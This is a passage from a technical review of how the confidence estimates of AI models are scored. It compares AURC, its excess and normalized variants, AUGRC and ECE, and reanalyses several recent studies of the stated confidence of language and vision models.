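$$0.6 \times 0.10 + \int_{0.6}^{1}\left(0.6 - \frac{0.3}{\varphi}\right)d\varphi = 0.30 - 0.3\ln\frac{1}{0.6} \approx 0.147.$$

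Geifman and colleagues show that a perfect ranking of answers with overall error rate $r$ has an AURC of about $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$, which is 0.050 here. C's overconfidence does not affect its AURC because AURC, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the answers.

The area under a risk-coverage curve doesn't show at which coverages the curve is low. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that when two curves cross, the better choice depends on the coverage the user needs. In an earlier example, a calibrated reporter gave confidence 1.0 to 200 of the 1,000 answers and 0.625 to the rest. Its AURC is 0.179, worse than B's, but it makes no errors on the 200 answers it gave 1.0, and its error rate stays below B's until about 27 per cent coverage.

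### Ties and file order

The value of 0.30 for A depends on breaking ties at random. The AURC formula requires a ranking of all $n$ answers, which a constant reporter doesn't provide. Geifman and colleagues define the measure for $n$ different confidence values, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) also assumes no ties. Language models often state only a few different confidence values, so this assumption often fails for them.

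Many sorting routines leave tied items in their original order. A's curve then describes the order of the questions in the file:

| Order of the 1,000 answers in the file | AURC for A |
|---|---|
| Random (expected value) | 0.300 |
| H, then L | 0.147 |
| L, then H | 0.483 |
| All correct answers, then all wrong ones | 0.050 |
| All wrong answers, then all correct ones | 0.661 |

A file sorted by subject or difficulty could easily put H first, and a constant reporter would then match B. If someone grouped the results by grade before computing the curve, the constant reporter could even match a perfect ranking.

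Gogulapati avoids this by giving each group of tied answers its expected error rate under a random order. If $k_0$ answers with $e_0$ errors come before a tied group in which a share $p$ is wrong, the expected error rate after $k$ answers is $(e_0 + p(k-k_0))/k$. This formula gives the values above for A, B and C without shuffling.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) instead sweeps a confidence threshold and joins the resulting points with straight lines. All tied answers then enter together, which removes the effect of file order but leaves the curve undefined at coverages below its first point. A reports the same confidence for every answer, so it has only one point, at full coverage. If the code extends the curve leftwards as a horizontal line, A scores 0.30. If it draws a line to the origin, A scores 0.15. If it integrates only between the points it has, A scores zero and B scores 0.08,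 so A ranks ahead of B.

Another option is to break ties with a second score, as *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) does for vote-based scores. This is reasonable if the system in use will also break ties that way, but the result then measures the two scores together. For example, if B's confidence were used to break A's ties, A would have the same AURC as B.

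### Accuracy and ranking in one number

A low AURC can come from informative confidence or from an accurate model. A constant reporter's AURC is always the error rate $r$, so a model that is right 95 per cent of the time and gives every answer the same confidence has an AURC of 0.050, the same as a perfect ranking in the running example. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which studies the identification of molecules, makes the converse point that a model with many errors has a high AURC even if its confidence separates them perfectly.

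This affects how to read a comparison in *Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026). They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a label and a probability, on sentiment and emotion in Indonesian regional languages and on the same material in Indonesian. In the regional languages, Jev's ECE was lower by 0.036 and 0.020 on the two sentiment datasets and not significantly different on the emotion dataset. Its AURC was higher on all three, by 0.058, 0.039 and 0.090. They concluded that Jev's probabilities stay calibrated while its ability to rank its own errors declines.

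The ECE result supports the claim about calibration, but the AURC result doesn't establish the claim about ranking, because Jev was also less accurate in the regional languages. Giving it the Indonesian version of a sentence raised accuracy in every regional language, by 0.5 to 37.2 percentage points. Even with a perfect ranking, AURC rises from 0.005 to 0.050 when the error rate goes from 10 to 30 per cent, so AURC could change by the reported amount without the ranking getting worse. Fadli and colleagues account for this when they compare Jev with larger language models, attributing the larger models' lower AURC partly to having fewer errors to rank.

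### Excess AURC and its normalized version

Geifman and colleagues tried to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same answers. The result, *excess AURC*, is 0.250 for A, 0.096 for both B and C, and zero for a perfect ranking.

They intended it for comparisons across problems, but subtraction removes only part of the effect. A constant reporter has an excess AURC of

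$$r - \bigl[r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)\bigr] = -(1-r)\ln(1-r),$$

which still depends on the error rate. For the constant reporter on the model with 95 per cent accuracy it is 0.049, about half of B's. Excess AURC would therefore rank uninformative confidence above B's.

Cattelan and Silva's *normalized AURC* divides the excess by its value for a random ranking:

$$\frac{\mathrm{AURC} - \mathrm{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{r - \mathrm{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}.$$

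Every constant reporter now scores 1, whatever the model's accuracy, and B and C score 0.386. The division can change published comparisons. Geifman and colleagues report an excess AURC for an ordinary classifier's confidence of 0.0042 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and 0.0048 on CIFAR-10. With their error rates of 3.5 and 6.4 per cent, the normalized values are about 0.12 and 0.08, so confidence looks slightly better on SVHN before normalization but clearly worse after it.

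### AUGRC and the weight of confident errors

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to AURC for another reason, which neither subtraction nor division addresses. An error among the most confident answers raises the error rate at almost every coverage, and raises it most where the system keeps few answers. *UtilityBench* (2026) writes AURC as a weighted sum of errors, in which an error in place $j$ has weight

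$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac{1}{k}.$$

With 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds 0.0075 to AURC and one in the middle adds 0.0007, about a tenth as much.

Ten answers are enough to show the consequence. Each row below describes a different model.

| Places of the wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
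| 5 and 6 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The models in the top two rows have the same accuracy and AUROC, but one has twice the AURC of the other. The model in the bottom row is less accurate and ranks its answers worse than the model in the top row, yet it has a better AURC. Traub and colleagues give a similar example with 20 predictions and argue that a summary measure should never improve when accuracy and ranking both get worse.

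Their alternative, *AUGRC*, is the area under the curve of *generalized risk* against coverage. Selective risk divides the number of accepted errors by the number of accepted answers, while generalized risk divides it by the number of all answers. At 60 per cent coverage, B's generalized risk is 60/1,000, or 0.06, compared with a selective risk of 0.10. An error's weight now falls linearly from first place to last, and an error at the top counts only twice as much as one in the middle.

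For answers that are either right or wrong, Traub and colleagues derive an exact link with AUROC and accuracy, written here as $a$:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

This is the probability that a randomly drawn answer is wrong and yet ranks above another randomly drawn answer, with ties counted as half. For A it is $0.5 \times 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.15$, and for B and C it is $0.214 \times 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.09$. (In the table of ten answers, the values are slightly higher because each is a sum over ten points instead of an integral.)

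Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of computing confidence on six image datasets, and on five of the six, the top three changed when AUGRC replaced AURC. On CIFAR-10, one method had better accuracy and AUROC than another but a worse AURC, because of a few very confident errors. Many of the misclassified images were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC may also magnify the effect of labelling mistakes.

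Whether AURC weights confident errors too heavily depends on how the confidence scores will be used. An error among the most confident 5 per cent of answers matters a great deal to someone who will act only on those answers, and AURC reflects this better than AUGRC does.

AUGRC also can't reveal uninformative confidence by itself. Traub and colleagues want it to reward accuracy as well as ranking, since the method used to obtain confidence can affect the classifier too. As a result, a constant reporter scores half the error rate, which can be very low:

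| | AURC | Excess AURC | Normalized AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.150 |
| B and C | 0.147 | 0.096 | 0.386 | 0.090 |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Constant reporter, model with 95% accuracy | 0.050 | 0.049 | 1 | 0.025 |

The constant reporter in the last row has the best AUGRC in the table, even though its confidence carries no information. Only normalized AURC puts it level with A. Papers that report AURC or AUGRC should therefore also give the value for random ranking, $r$ or $r/2$ respectively. Accuracy and AUROC together determine AUGRC, so reporting both is more informative than reporting AUGRC alone.

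All these measures weight every error equally. *UtilityBench* proves that two systems can have the same AURC and excess AURC even when one is highly confident in its serious errors and the other in its minor ones.

### Related measures for language models

An *accuracy-rejection curve* plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. Accuracy is one minus risk, and the share rejected is one minus coverage, so the area under this curve is one minus AURC. That gives 0.70 for A, 0.853 for B and C, and 0.950 for a perfect ranking. Traub and colleagues note that this area has the same problems as AURC.

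The *prediction rejection ratio*, common in work on uncertainty in language models, measures how much of the gap between random and perfect rejection a reporter closes:

$$\frac{\text{area}_{\text{random}} - \text{area}_{\text{reporter}}}{\text{area}_{\text{random}} - \text{area}_{\text{perfect}}}.$$

The ratio is 0 for a constant reporter and 1 for a perfect ranking, whatever the accuracy. Between those values, it depends on which type of risk the curve plots. With selective risk, the ratio equals one minus normalized AURC, which is 0.614 for B. With generalized risk, it equals $2 \times \mathrm{AUROC} - 1$, which is 0.571 for B. The ratio can also use graded scores for answer quality, which helps when answers are long and only partly right, but the relationship with AUROC then no longer holds.

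*Coverage at a fixed error rate* is easier to relate to a decision. If users accept an error rate of up to 10 per cent, they can keep 60 per cent of B's answers and none of A's. At a limit of 30 per cent, they can keep all the answers from both. At 5 per cent, they can keep none from either, although B's confidence is just as informative. The result therefore depends heavily on the limit, especially when a reporter uses few confidence values.

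Measuring this coverage on the same answers used to choose the threshold overstates it. Gogulapati chose thresholds on images separate from the test set and accepted a threshold only if a statistical upper bound on its error rate was below a set limit. The classifier was right on 92.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images. With a limit of 5 per cent and 1,000 images for choosing the threshold, a score based on the spread of the predicted probabilities kept 84.8 per cent of the test images, of which 2.1 per cent were wrong. With only 250 images, a weaker score based on distances inside the network could not meet the requirement at any threshold. A constant reporter gives every image the same confidence, so it must keep all of them or none, and here it must keep none because the overall error rate of 7.1 per cent exceeds the limit.

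AURC is also uncertain when the test set is small. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses 917 images and reports AURC separately for each split of the data, citing the analysis of sampling bias and variance in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024). If confidence is random and has no ties, the standard deviation of AURC is about $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$ for $n$ answers with a fixed error rate $r$. With 1,000 answers and 300 errors, that is 0.014.

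### Recalibrating a research assistant

Recalibration that keeps the answers in the same order by confidence changes neither the risk-coverage curve nor AUROC. A study of a photonics research assistant shows both kinds of measure before and after recalibration.

In *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval*, Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami (2025) built a research assistant from OpenAI's language models. The assistant rates its ability to answer a question as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and searches the literature if the rating is low. They wrote 60 test questions, ten in each of six categories, and ran each one under 18 combinations of settings, for a total of 1,080 runs. Graders judged that 85 per cent of the final answers matched the reference answers.

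| | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.325 | 0.079 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.164 | 0.076 |

Isotonic regression halved ECE and barely changed AURC. Bhavsar and colleagues interpret the small drop in AURC as better discrimination between right and wrong answers. But isotonic regression can only merge neighbouring confidence levels, not reverse their order, and merging can lower AURC when the original order was wrong. For the earlier reporter that gave 0.68 to H and 0.73 to L, merging the two levels would reduce AURC from 0.483 to 0.30, which is still no better than chance.

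The drop is also too small to interpret. If the AURC values come from 60 answers, moving one wrong answer from fifth place to sixth changes AURC by $1/(60 \times 5) = 0.0033$, slightly more than the reported difference. With nine errors among 60 answers, random confidence without ties gives an average AURC of 0.15 with a standard deviation of about 0.045, so even the raw value of 0.079 is only about 1.6 standard deviations better than chance.

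The paper doesn't state how many answers the calibration results cover or whether the researchers fitted the regression on separate data. An isotonic fit evaluated on its own data would have an ECE of zero, because each fitted value equals the accuracy of the answers that receive it. The reported ECE of 0.164 therefore suggests that they evaluated the fit on other answers or used a different definition of correctness. If the 85 per cent accuracy applies to the same answers, normalized AURC fell from 0.49 to 0.46 while ECE halved.

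## Measurements of existing models: low calibration error with little information

In one experiment, GPT-4 behaved almost exactly like reporter A. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked language models to state their confidence in answers to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 solved 93.6 per cent of the problems and gave every answer 100 per cent confidence. ECE was therefore $1 - 0.936 = 0.064$, which looks good, but AUROC was 0.50, as it is for any constant reporter.

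With a plain prompt, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.310 and an AUROC of 0.81 on the same set. The reasoning prompt thus removed four fifths of the calibration error, but also all the information in the confidence about which answers were wrong. Xiong and colleagues explain that prompts of this kind raised accuracy while reported confidence stayed between 80 and 100 per cent. The calibration error therefore fell because accuracy moved closer to the reported confidence, which had not improved.

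### Stated confidence in 2023 and 2024

The same study covered five models and eight question sets. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.18, compared with 0.52 for GPT-3, and an average AUROC of 0.627, compared with 0.513. Most stated confidence values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%.

Agreement among several sampled answers worked much better on arithmetic. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, with step-by-step reasoning in both rows:

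| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated with a single answer | 0.101 | 0.548 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.063 | 0.927 |

ECE improves only modestly, while AUROC rises from near chance to very good. Agreement does well on both measures here, as does reporter B, so a low ECE is not evidence that confidence is uninformative. The advantage was smaller on professional law questions, where AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.656.

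Choosing a method by ECE can also mean choosing one that is worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Xiong and colleagues compared ways of combining several lists of guesses from GPT-4. On business ethics questions, a method that fits probabilities to the order of the guesses had an ECE of 0.038 and an AUROC of 0.676. A method that weights agreement by the stated confidence had a far worse ECE, 0.202, but a higher AUROC, 0.844.

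In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran a larger benchmark with 10 datasets, 11 models and 17 prompts. Average accuracy ranged from about 0.5 on the hardest dataset to 0.9 on the easiest, but average confidence stayed high throughout, so ECE mostly reflected how hard the questions were. Larger models had lower ECE, about 0.1 for those with at least 70 billion parameters. Most of that improvement came from higher accuracy rather than less overconfidence.

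Calibration depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. For the larger models, the best prompt reduced ECE to about 0.07. It asked for a probability, explained at length what the number should reflect and gave five examples. For small models, the same prompt made the reports less reliable, and asking only for "the probability that your answer is correct" worked best. Yang and colleagues use this sensitivity to explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether stated confidence is well calibrated.

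The benchmark results include resolution but not AUROC. Resolution was generally low because most models mostly reported the same few confidence values, and the elaborate prompt raised it only slightly. An ECE of 0.07 was therefore little evidence of whether the reported confidence was useful.

### Three signals on the same questions

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* tests whether ECE identifies the more informative signal. It uses five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and six question sets. Three sets cover facts, with well-known facts from PopQA, obscure facts from PopQA, and difficult ones from SimpleQA. The other three contain GSM8K problems, easier MATH problems, and harder MATH problems. Each combination of a model and a question set is a "cell" with 500 questions.

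The researchers derived three confidence signals:

- For stated confidence, the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and each label stood for a fixed probability.
- For agreement, the model answered the question ten times.
- For the internal probe, a small classifier read the model's activations at the end of the prompt and predicted whether its sampled answers would disagree more than was typical for that cell.

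Before running the experiment, they registered a prediction that agreement would be best calibrated, the probe second and stated confidence worst. They would accept it only if the 95 per cent interval for the difference in ECE between the best and worst signals excluded zero. ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement. The interval for the largest difference ran from −0.016 to 0.027, so the prediction failed.

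Those values came from partly different sets of questions, because not every signal was available in every cell. A fairer comparison uses the 842 test questions, from ten cells, that had all three signals. The models answered 28 per cent of them correctly. The last column is the Brier skill score, calculated here from the published Brier scores and this 28 per cent base rate.

| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
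|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 | 0.15 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 | 0.25 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.28 |

With 15 bins, ECE ranks the signals in the opposite order from resolution and the Brier score. Stated confidence has about half the calibration error and about half the resolution of agreement. Agreement has the better Brier score because its resolution is 0.032 higher, while its reliability error is 0.006 higher.

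Part of the difference in ECE is sampling noise. On 842 questions, a perfectly calibrated reporter whose answers filled ten bins evenly would have an expected ECE of about 0.034, nearly three times the value for a constant. The researchers suggest that agreement's ECE may also be higher because ten samples give a coarse score that is often close to 0 or 1.

### Recalibration before scoring

The Qwen2.5 models may have described their own accuracy poorly despite the low ECE of their stated confidence. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher, so the average was at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the share was similar on the 842 matched questions, where accuracy was 0.28, the ECE of the raw numbers was at least 0.5.

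The 0.037 in the table differs from those numbers in two ways. The table uses the five labels instead of the numbers, and the researchers recalibrated each signal separately in each cell before scoring it. After recalibration, stated confidence never exceeded 0.50 in nine of the ten cells. The low ECE therefore describes the fitted values, which were close to each cell's base rate because the labels did little to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

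Recalibration also affects how to interpret the resolution of 0.032. Fitting each cell separately builds that cell's accuracy into the recalibrated values, so even uninformative labels would get higher values in easy cells than in hard ones. If accuracy varied between the ten cells with a standard deviation of 0.18, this alone would produce a resolution of 0.032. Variation of that size is plausible, since accuracy ranged from 13 to 59 per cent across five of the mathematics cells.

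The correlations between signals support this reading. Raw stated confidence and probe scores had a pooled rank correlation of only 0.086. Recalibration within cells raised it to 0.83, which the researchers attribute mostly to differences in difficulty between cells. All three signals share the effect of those differences, so the gaps in resolution between signals are more trustworthy than the ratios. Agreement separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, and "twice the resolution" may well understate its advantage within a cell.

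Recalibration can make an overconfident model look underconfident. With a cut-off of 0.5, the researchers counted 86 answers with low stated confidence and high agreement, and only nine with high stated confidence and low agreement. They warn that this imbalance is largely an artefact, because recalibrated stated confidence rarely exceeded the cut-off.

The comparison also leaves out the most extreme case, the version of the 7-billion-parameter model without chat training, which used essentially two labels, "certain" and "no idea". The researchers had decided in advance to drop stated confidence from any cell with fewer than three distinct values, and this rule excluded the model from all six question sets.

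Like P(IK), the probe reads the model's activations before the model answers, so it can distinguish between questions but not between answers to the same question. On nine of 11 factual cells, a classifier that used only the words of the question predicted disagreement at least as well as the probe did at the first layer where the probe became informative. Some of the probe's resolution may therefore come from recognizing types of hard question, although the probe generally predicted better at later layers.

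Fitted probes also have a built-in advantage on ECE over a model's unfitted stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), probes trained to predict whether a forecasting model's answers would prove correct had much lower ECE than the model's stated confidence. Training on outcomes pulls a probe's average confidence towards the base rate, so it would lower ECE even if the activations contained little information.

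Their other tests give better evidence that the probes read something useful. They removed news articles from the prompt and measured how much the forecast, the probe's reading and the written reasoning each changed. The change in the forecast had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in the probe's reading and 0.22 with the change in the written reasoning. These results show that the probe responds to the evidence behind a forecast, but they don't establish whether it picks out the wrong forecasts. Sarfati and colleagues note that a probe can be calibrated without discriminating.

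### A near-constant report on degraded photographs

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, studied the confidence of Qwen2-VL-2B without recalibrating it. The model, which has about two billion parameters and accepts images, named the dish in 100 food photographs by choosing from four options. It repeated the task on copies with six kinds of damage, such as blur, glare and low light, each at three levels of severity, making 19 conditions including the clean photographs.

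The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 across all conditions. Its accuracy was 0.99 on clean images but fell to 0.22, slightly below chance, in severe low light, where its average confidence was still 0.87.

ECE therefore followed accuracy. It was 0.090 on the clean images and 0.650 in severe low light. These values are the gaps between accuracy and a stated confidence of 0.90 or 0.87. The lowest ECE in any condition was 0.036, for images that Ferdous had shrunk severely and enlarged again. Accuracy on those images happened to be 0.92, close to the usual stated confidence, and the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.50.

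Ferdous then tried temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every report by a constant $T$. Fitting on clean images gave $T = 0.5$, which squares the odds. A report of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 0.988, or odds of 81 to 1. On clean images, accuracy was 0.99 and ECE dropped to 0.002. In severe low light, scaling raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. ECE fell in 14 of the 19 conditions and rose in the other five, which all had accuracy of 0.93 or lower. No single temperature could have calibrated the reports in every condition, because the reports were nearly identical in conditions with very different accuracy.

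#### How many errors support the contrast with token probability

The study's main result is that the average probability of the answer's tokens detects errors that stated confidence misses. On clean images, AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token probability, but both figures depend on a single wrong answer, because accuracy was 0.99 on 100 images. An AUROC of 0.92 here means only that about eight of the 99 correct answers had lower token probability than that error. Random confidence would score at least that high 9 per cent of the time.

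The bootstrap interval of 0.86 to 0.97 does not reflect this weakness. Every resample that contains an error contains the same error, so the interval shows how the correct answers vary but not how another error would rank. Ferdous calls the difference statistically robust in four conditions because their intervals do not overlap, but all four conditions have exactly one error.

| Condition | Errors in 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability |
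|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Mild low light | 1 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Mild compression | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Severe blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe shrinking and enlarging | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

In conditions with only one error, the AUROC of stated confidence ranges from 0.39 to 1.00, so these values are little evidence about the model. The seven conditions with between five and 13 errors give a better test. Across them, AUROC averages 0.64 for stated confidence and 0.93 for token probability, and in four of the seven the two intervals do not overlap. The contrast is therefore real for moderate damage, although stated confidence does somewhat better than the results on clean images suggest. The 53 errors are weaker evidence than their number implies, because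 every condition uses the same 100 photographs and one difficult photograph may cause errors in several conditions.

Severe low light, which produced more errors than all other conditions combined, is an exception to the main result. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 (interval 0.54 to 0.80), and token probability had 0.62 (interval 0.48 to 0.75). Stated confidence retained some information even though its average barely changed, and token probability was no better. Neither would have warned a user that most answers had become wrong.

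Ferdous also tested SmolVLM, another small model, which stated a usable confidence only once in 15 attempts across three prompts. Its token probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers less well than Qwen2-VL's, with an AUROC of 0.67 under severe glare (26 errors) and 0.54 in severe low light (58 errors).

Qwen2-VL's near-constant reports may partly come from the prompt. Ferdous tried three wordings on five images and chose the only one whose replies gave both an answer and a confidence. That wording included an example answer with a confidence of 85. With this prompt, the model gave nearly uninformative reports on most images, but a different wording might have produced more variation.

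### Round numbers and the choice of scale

Newer and larger models also concentrate their stated confidence on a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100 on questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects), GSM8K and TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions). The prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers.

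| Model | Favourite report | Share of reports | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

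GPT-5.2 has the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC. Apart from one tie in ECE, both measures rank the six models in the same order, so a reader who saw only ECE would not have been misled about how these models compare.

However, some of the AUROC values look too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100 for 68.4 per cent of its answers and was right on 79 per cent of those, barely more than its overall accuracy of 78 per cent. If these figures came from a single dataset, 69 per cent of the correct answers and 65 per cent of the wrong ones would have a confidence of 100. Even a perfect ranking of the rest would then give an AUROC of only 0.57, compared with the published 0.79. Dai and Wang averaged over three datasets, so the AUROC could be higher than 0.57, but the results would have to differ greatly between datasets for it to reach 0.79.

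Dai and Wang also changed the scale. When they asked for numbers from 60 to 100, the models did not spread their reports over the new range. The middle 90 per cent of Qwen3-30B's reports covered only 3.1 per cent of it, just over one point. When they set the range at 0 to 73, at least 71 per cent of each model's reports were still multiples of five, so the preference for round numbers does not depend on the familiar endpoints.

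They recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which gave all the models they tested a higher M-ratio than 0 to 100 did. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.68 for Qwen3-30B. The pattern held at three sampling temperatures for the two models they checked.

The M-ratio is weak evidence for this recommendation, though a shorter scale may still help. Dai and Wang define both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ by how often confidence exceeds a threshold for correct and for wrong answers, which is essentially the problem that led Cacioli to withdraw the M-ratios for open-ended questions. The thresholds for meta-$d'$ were 0.90 and 0.95, the confidence values that four of the six models reported most often, so a small shift in rounding can move many answers across a threshold.

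*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, the Qwen2.5 study, gives clearer evidence that the form of the question matters. It compares confidence given as a 0-to-100 number with confidence given as one of five labels, and compares both with a choice to answer or pass. The rank correlation between numbers and labels was only 0.13, far below the 0.60 minimum the researchers had set in advance.

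The models' decisions to pass sometimes contradicted their reported confidence. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed 27 per cent of the time when they had reported confidence of 90 or more. Because the formats agreed so little, a finding that a model's confidence is uninformative applies only to the format that produced it.

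### Larger models on MMLU

A model that reports 95 per cent confidence in every answer appears better calibrated as its accuracy approaches 95 per cent. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions ranges from 38.8 per cent for Gemma 3 1B to 95.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A constant confidence of 0.95 would have an ECE of 0.56 at the lower accuracy and 0.001 at the higher one, but an AUROC of 0.50 at both.

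Cacioli collected answers and stated confidence from 33 models in March and April 2026, using up to 1,500 questions per model. The study measured AUROC but not calibration error, so the results cannot show how often low ECE and weak discrimination occur together. They do show that the stated confidence of many recent models is informative. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, 0.806. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.792, DeepSeek-R1 0.769, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.765 and GPT-5.4 0.649. Gemma 3 1B had 0.498, which is chance level.

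Discrimination has thus improved since 2023 in some models but not in all. GPT-5.4 scores close to GPT-4's average of 0.627 in Xiong and colleagues' experiment, though the questions and prompts differ too much for a direct comparison. The atlas reports 0.621 for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, while Dai and Wang found 0.82 for the same model.

Cacioli also checked for saturation, counting reports of 90 or more as high confidence. Under this check, a signal is invalid if confidence is high on at least 95 per cent of the errors or low on at least half of the correct answers. Four Gemma 3 models failed, the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro was indeterminate and the other 28 models passed. Confidence can therefore be strongly concentrated near the top of the scale and still differ usefully between 90 and 100.

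A model can pass a test of its confidence in one format and fail in another. In a separate, earlier test, Cacioli asked 20 of the models whether to keep or withdraw each answer. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95 per cent of its correct answers, although its numerical confidence on MMLU discriminated well. Three Gemma 3 models did acceptably on the keep-or-withdraw test, but their numerical confidence discriminated at close to chance. Across the 20 models, the AUROC values from the two tests had a rank correlation of zero.

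#### Subjects and scarce errors

Confidence separated correct from incorrect answers best on applied subjects such as law and medicine, with an average AUROC of 0.750, and worst on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). Difficulty does not explain this in any simple way, since the applied questions had the lowest average accuracy.

Results for single models within single subject areas are much less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall AUROC of 0.712, with 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science. Cacioli argues that sampling noise cannot explain the difference, because the two bootstrap intervals are far apart. But the science interval, 0.470 to 0.497, is suspiciously narrow. An interval this narrow can arise when the model gives almost every error its usual top confidence. Resampling those errors cannot show how new errors would rank.

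The same scarcity of errors limits the whole atlas. Its 33 models and six subject areas make 198 combinations, with a median of 20 errors each, and 28 combinations have fewer than ten. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, the models' overall AUROC correlated at 0.868 between halves, but the pattern of a model's six subject scores had a median correlation of only 0.157. The atlas can therefore be used to rank models, but not to decide which subjects to trust a particular model on.

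#### A constant created by software

GPT-oss-120B's confidence appeared uninformative because of a data-processing mistake. The first version of the atlas reported an AUROC of 0.530 for the model and described its confidence as unusually erratic. The software had failed to find a number in 980 of the model's 1,500 replies and had filled in 50 each time. On the 518 answers that remain after exclusions, AUROC was 0.800. This corrected figure is provisional because those answers are not a random sample. The mistake shows why researchers should count missing reports before they judge a model's confidence.

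#### Better doubt or fewer confident errors

A newer model may have a higher AUROC because it lowers its confidence on the errors it still makes, or because it no longer makes the confident errors that reduced the older model's AUROC. Cacioli separated these two causes by looking at questions that the older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70.

| Older and newer model | AUROC | Share of these errors corrected | Change in confidence on those still wrong |
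|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 82.6% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 35.0% | −7.9 points |

Gemma improved mainly by correcting its predecessor's errors. Gemma 4 31B also got 32 questions wrong that its predecessor had answered correctly, and its average confidence on them was 90.8. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected fewer of its predecessor's errors, but its average confidence on those that remained fell from 89.1 to 81.2. In later Opus models, accuracy continued to rise while AUROC stayed near 0.80.

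## Training experiments: calibration error falls while ranking does not improve

Measurements of finished models show that low ECE and weak discrimination can occur together, but not why. In a training experiment, researchers change how a model learns to report confidence and compare its ECE and AUROC before and after. In several such experiments, ECE fell sharply while AUROC stayed flat or fell, although in others both improved.

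### The RLCR reward

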